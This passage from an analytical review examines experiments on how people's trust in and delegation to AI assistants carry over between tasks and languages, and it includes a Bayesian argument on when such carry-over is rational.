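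Gallegos and colleagues suggest an explanation that may account for the difference between their result and these. Their messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which readers can find convincing whoever wrote them. The researchers expect an AI label to reduce persuasiveness more when the text tries to sound human and personal. Charity appeals often do, and a reader moved by one may feel deceived on learning that no person wrote it. No one has tested this explanation by putting the same labels on factual and emotional appeals for the same charity. The WWF advertisements would suit such a test because the assistant already had recipes for rewriting a passage as a personal story or as statistics.

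## Experiments on beliefs across tasks, and whether carry-over is a mistake

The writing experiment suggests that starting in Spanish made people use the assistant less in English, but it produced too little data on their opinions of the assistant to explain why. In other experiments, researchers have asked people how good they think an AI is as they move from one task to another. In some of these experiments, the researchers also fixed the AI's accuracy in advance, so they knew when people should have relied on it.

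### Errors on one crop and delegation on another

In the 2024 experiment by Erlei and colleagues, 611 people in the United States and Britain played a farmer who had to predict how much water two invented crops needed. In each round they saw the hours of sunshine, the temperature and the wind speed. One crop was easy to predict because its needs depended almost entirely on wind speed, and the instructions told participants to concentrate on that. The other was hard because all three numbers affected its needs and participants had to work out the rule themselves.

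Participants first studied 20 example rounds showing the AI's prediction and error for each crop, along with a graph of its errors for each crop. They then made ten practice predictions with feedback. In the ten rounds that counted, they made a prediction for each crop and chose separately for each one whether to replace it with the AI's prediction, which they could not see. A perfect prediction was worth £2.50, and each point of error cost about 7p.

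The researchers built three versions of the AI. The first used the true formula for both crops, so its only errors came from random variation that nobody could predict. The second made large additional errors on the hard crop, and the third made them on the easy crop. The random variation was either small in every round, or usually zero and occasionally large, which gave six groups of about 100 people. The table shows how often participants delegated a prediction when the AI was as good as possible at that crop.

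| Crop to predict | Random variation | AI also good at the other crop | AI bad at the other crop | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | small, constant | 46% | 35% | 0.034 |
| Easy | rare, large | 52% | 41% | 0.038 |
| Hard | small, constant | 78% | 73% | 0.22 |
| Hard | rare, large | 71% | 82% | 0.015 |

Errors on the hard crop lowered delegation of the easy one by 11 percentage points under both kinds of variation. This cost participants money, since almost none could predict the easy crop as well as the AI. The evidence is only moderately strong, because in regressions that correct for multiple tests, the fall from 52% to 41% is significant only after adjusting for participants' numeracy and attitude to risk.

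Errors on the easy crop made no significant difference to delegation of the hard crop in one comparison and increased it in the other. Erlei and colleagues had not expected the increase. It also violates choice independence, but it is the opposite of what the journalist in *Mind the Gap!* does. Biswas and colleagues mention only the decrease when they cite this experiment as background to their writing study.

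The experiment also gives evidence on whether carry-over comes from a false belief or a bad decision. When variation was small and constant, participants who had seen the AI fail on the hard crop had less confidence in its predictions for the easy one. When variation was rare and large, their confidence in those predictions and their estimates of its accuracy did not change significantly, yet they delegated less. Both explanations may therefore be right, although with groups of 100, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in belief.

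Erlei and colleagues point out that the two tasks were very similar. Some participants may have formed a single opinion of how well the AI predicts water needs, which would be harder with tasks as different as image recognition and mental health diagnosis.

### Familiar cases, other systems and expert teams

People often can't check an AI's work in the area where they need it most. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) had 300 people judge a simulated AI's labels for pictures. Half of them saw animals and half saw shapes. Some pictures were familiar, such as a dog or a circle, and others showed obscure animals or invented shapes. Participants received no feedback, so they could spot errors only on the familiar pictures. When the AI began to get those wrong, they also agreed with it less on the unfamiliar ones.

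Biswas and colleagues cite this result and the crop experiment as evidence that people don't judge an AI task by task. But these participants had no other evidence about the unfamiliar pictures. As Pareek and colleagues acknowledge, carry-over leads to appropriate trust when the AI is about equally accurate on both kinds of picture, and to unwarranted trust or distrust when it isn't.

Carry-over may extend to separate systems. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, designed a survey experiment to test whether seeing one algorithm perform badly puts people off unrelated ones. According to the summary in Biswas and colleagues (2026), it does. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 participants, on government uses of AI such as allocating benefits. They found that people generalise more broadly from an algorithm's failure than from a person's,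 because they treat algorithms as members of one group. Carry-over between unrelated systems is harder to defend than carry-over between two languages of the same model, since unrelated systems have less in common.

Experienced users can be more discriminating. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, organised trivia tournaments in which 23 expert players worked with AI teammates that could answer some questions on their own. Teams could prevent this by muting an AI, and they did so up to 30% more on topics where the AIs did worse, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams scored more points on average by muting than they would have by leaving the AIs on. However, each game had a theme, and an AI's recent accuracy best predicted muting, so the teams may have been reacting to mistakes they had just seen rather than remembering how good each AI was at each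 topic.

### Beliefs from one task to the next

Biswas and colleagues measured carry-over in beliefs directly in their 2026 experiment. They recruited 240 adults in the United States, who each did three tasks with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. The tasks were finding grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about images. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images, and they randomised the order of the tasks.

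Each task had ten trials, for 7,200 in all. On every trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer and the AI's. They also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in their own ability.

Participants who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next with a belief about 3 points higher in the main model (coefficient 0.296) and about 4 points higher in a simpler regression (0.432). Biswas and colleagues conclude that people carry their impression of the AI from task to task.

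Part of this association must have another cause. Someone who is optimistic about AI in general will tend to have a high belief both at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if nothing carries over. Such differences between people were large, with each additional point on a five-point scale of willingness to trust automation going with a starting belief 8.4 points higher. When the researchers checked the carry-over result, they adjusted for AI literacy and enjoyment of thinking, but not for willingness to trust automation. When they compared each person only with themselves, the coefficient fell to 0.041 and was no longer significant (p = 0.41).

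That comparison probably overcorrects. It uses only two starting beliefs per person, and someone who starts the second task optimistic will also tend to finish it optimistic, which biases the estimate downwards. A better test uses the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task, which depended on the random order and not on the participant's personality. Each additional point of accuracy raised the next starting belief by 0.088 points (standard error 0.023). The AI was 60 points more accurate on the image task than on the grammar task, so coming from the image task raised the next starting belief by about 5 points more. This is good evidence that carry-over exists, but the effect is small. It could also partly reflect the tasks themselves, because the AI was always bad at grammar and good at images.

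Within each task, participants learned slowly. The researchers compared them with a Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs as probability theory prescribes. Suppose a participant thinks the AI has a 60% chance of being right, and holds this belief as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier answers, six of them correct. After one more correct answer, the belief should rise to 7/11, or 63.6%. The researchers measured how firmly participants held their beliefs by asking them in advance how a correct or an incorrect answer would change those beliefs. On average, participants moved 52% as far as a Bayesian would, which in this example would take them to only 61.9%. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because errors in measuring how firmly people held their beliefs would lower the estimate. Slow learning matters for carry-over because a mistaken first impression takes longer to correct.

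Biswas and colleagues found that self-confidence reduced delegation to the AI when beliefs about it were held constant. Their abstract reports this, but their introduction contradicts it, saying that self-confidence does not predict delegation after controlling for those beliefs. In the model that includes both, a 10-point increase in belief in the AI raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14% (p < 0.001). If practice makes people more confident in their own work, it could therefore make them use an assistant less without changing their opinion of it.

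These estimates also give a rough idea of how much carry-over in beliefs could affect behaviour. For someone with an even chance of delegating, a belief 5 points higher would raise that chance by only about 2 percentage points. If beliefs about a writing assistant have a similar effect, they can't easily explain a fall from 28 to 10 uses of the Drafter.

### When carry-over is rational

All these experiments treat one task as irrelevant to another. This is doubtful for an assistant that runs on one model, because a model that writes poor Spanish may have been badly trained or be too small, and either fault could also affect its English.

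Suppose a writer thinks the model is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong model produces a good draft 80% of the time in Spanish and 90% of the time in English. A weak one does so 40% of the time in Spanish and 60% in English. Before seeing any drafts, the writer should expect a good English draft with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.6 = 75%. If the first Spanish draft is bad, Bayes' rule gives

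P(strong) = (½ × 0.2) / (½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.6) = 0.25

P(good English draft) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.675.

After one bad Spanish draft, the writer correctly lowers their estimate of the chance of a good English draft from 75% to 67.5%. A change this small can reverse a decision. A writer whose own first drafts are good 70% of the time should use the assistant if its chance of a good draft is 75%, but write alone if it is 67.5%.

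The independence axiom does not rule this out, because it concerns preferences between lotteries with fixed probabilities. The Spanish draft has changed what the writer knows about the probabilities in English, so the writer faces a different choice and may choose differently.

Ignoring the Spanish drafts could even be the mistake. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) restate a standard result that more information never makes a Bayesian's decisions worse on average, because a Bayesian can disregard it. They show that more information can do harm when people misjudge how pieces of evidence are related, for example by counting the same evidence twice. For a bilingual writer, the harm would come from giving the Spanish drafts too much weight. The right weight depends on how closely the quality of a model's Spanish correlates with the quality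 of its English, which none of these experiments estimated.

The objection applies most clearly to the 2026 experiment. Participants stated their starting belief before they had seen the AI do the new task, so its record on the previous task was the best evidence they had. Starting afresh would be rational only if accuracy on one task did not predict accuracy on another. A carry-over of 5 points after a 60-point difference in accuracy is not obviously too much.

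### How far the two replies go

One reply is that people carry over bad impressions even when they have direct evidence about the task in front of them. In the introduction to *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas and colleagues point out that the 2024 participants had seen a separate graph of the AI's errors for each crop. Before they had to decide, they had seen 30 of its predictions for the easy crop, counting the examples and practice rounds. With that much direct evidence, the AI's performance on the hard crop should have had little effect on what they expected for the easy one. In the example above, a writer who saw ten good English drafts in a row after the bad Spanish draft would put the chance of another good English draft at 88.5%, compared with 89.5% without the Spanish draft.

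This reply is strong for the easy crop, where learning can hardly justify an 11-point fall in delegation. A very cautious participant might still have worried that an AI with a serious fault on one crop would eventually fail on the other. The result shows that some carry-over is a mistake when people have plenty of direct evidence, but the bilingual writers had much less evidence about the assistant's English, so it does not follow that they made the same mistake.

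The Spanish-first writers had some evidence about the assistant's English from the practice session just before their English advertisement, so they did not have to judge it from its Spanish alone. But the session was a tour of the tool, and the paper does not report how many English drafts the writers saw or how good they were. A few English drafts would not have made the Spanish ones irrelevant. After three good English drafts, the writer in the example should expect a 76% chance of another good one if there had been a bad Spanish draft, and 83% if there had not. The practice session therefore weakens the Bayesian explanation for the writing experiment but does not rule it out.

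A better test would give people different amounts of direct evidence about the second task. Rational carry-over should almost disappear as people get more of that evidence, while carry-over from a biased choice rule could persist. The researchers could also tell some participants that separate models handled the two languages, which would remove most of the reason to generalise from one to the other.

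### Advice to companies and the inequality claim

Biswas and colleagues advise companies to warn users when an assistant's performance differs between languages and, after adding a language, to evaluate how people use the assistant. They also want employers to consider how carry-over might affect their staff's work. In the 2026 paper, they suggest showing how reliable an AI is at each type of task and making different tasks look more distinct in the interface.

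Neither paper tests any of this advice. The crop experiment gives some reason to doubt that reliability displays would be enough, because carry-over occurred even though participants had an error graph for each crop. But every group had the graphs, so the effect might have been larger without them. Pareek and colleagues tested messages about an AI, though not warnings. After a period of errors, they told some participants that the model had been updated. Those participants' trust rose above its original level, while trust recovered only partly among people who received no message, even though the AI had become equally accurate for everyone. The message raised trust more than the AI's accuracy justified. A warning about Spanish might also go too far and put people off the whole product.

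The advice to study users' behaviour is easier to defend, because a company loses the same amount of use whether carry-over is rational or not. The company could offer a new language to a random half of its bilingual users and compare how much each half uses the assistant in English. This would avoid the writing experiment's main weakness, its small sample.

Biswas and colleagues also claim that carry-over could widen inequality between language groups. Languages with less training data tend to be spoken in poorer countries. The researchers argue that if a bad experience with AI in such a language also puts people off using it in English, people in those countries and immigrants in richer ones may adopt AI more slowly and miss out on its benefits.

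Only the first step of this argument, from a weaker language to less use in English, has any experimental support, and that comes from the writing experiment. No one measured adoption across countries or wages, and the donation experiment found no loss of money from using the Drafter less. A gap in uptake between countries would not be evidence of carry-over, because people would have good reason to use an assistant less in their own language if it worked poorly in that language.

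Carry-over could also narrow the gap, since starting in English was associated with more use of the Drafter in Spanish. If many speakers of less-resourced languages first try AI in English, a good experience might encourage them to use it in their own language. Whether they would benefit depends on how good the assistant is in that language, and some might come to rely on it too much.
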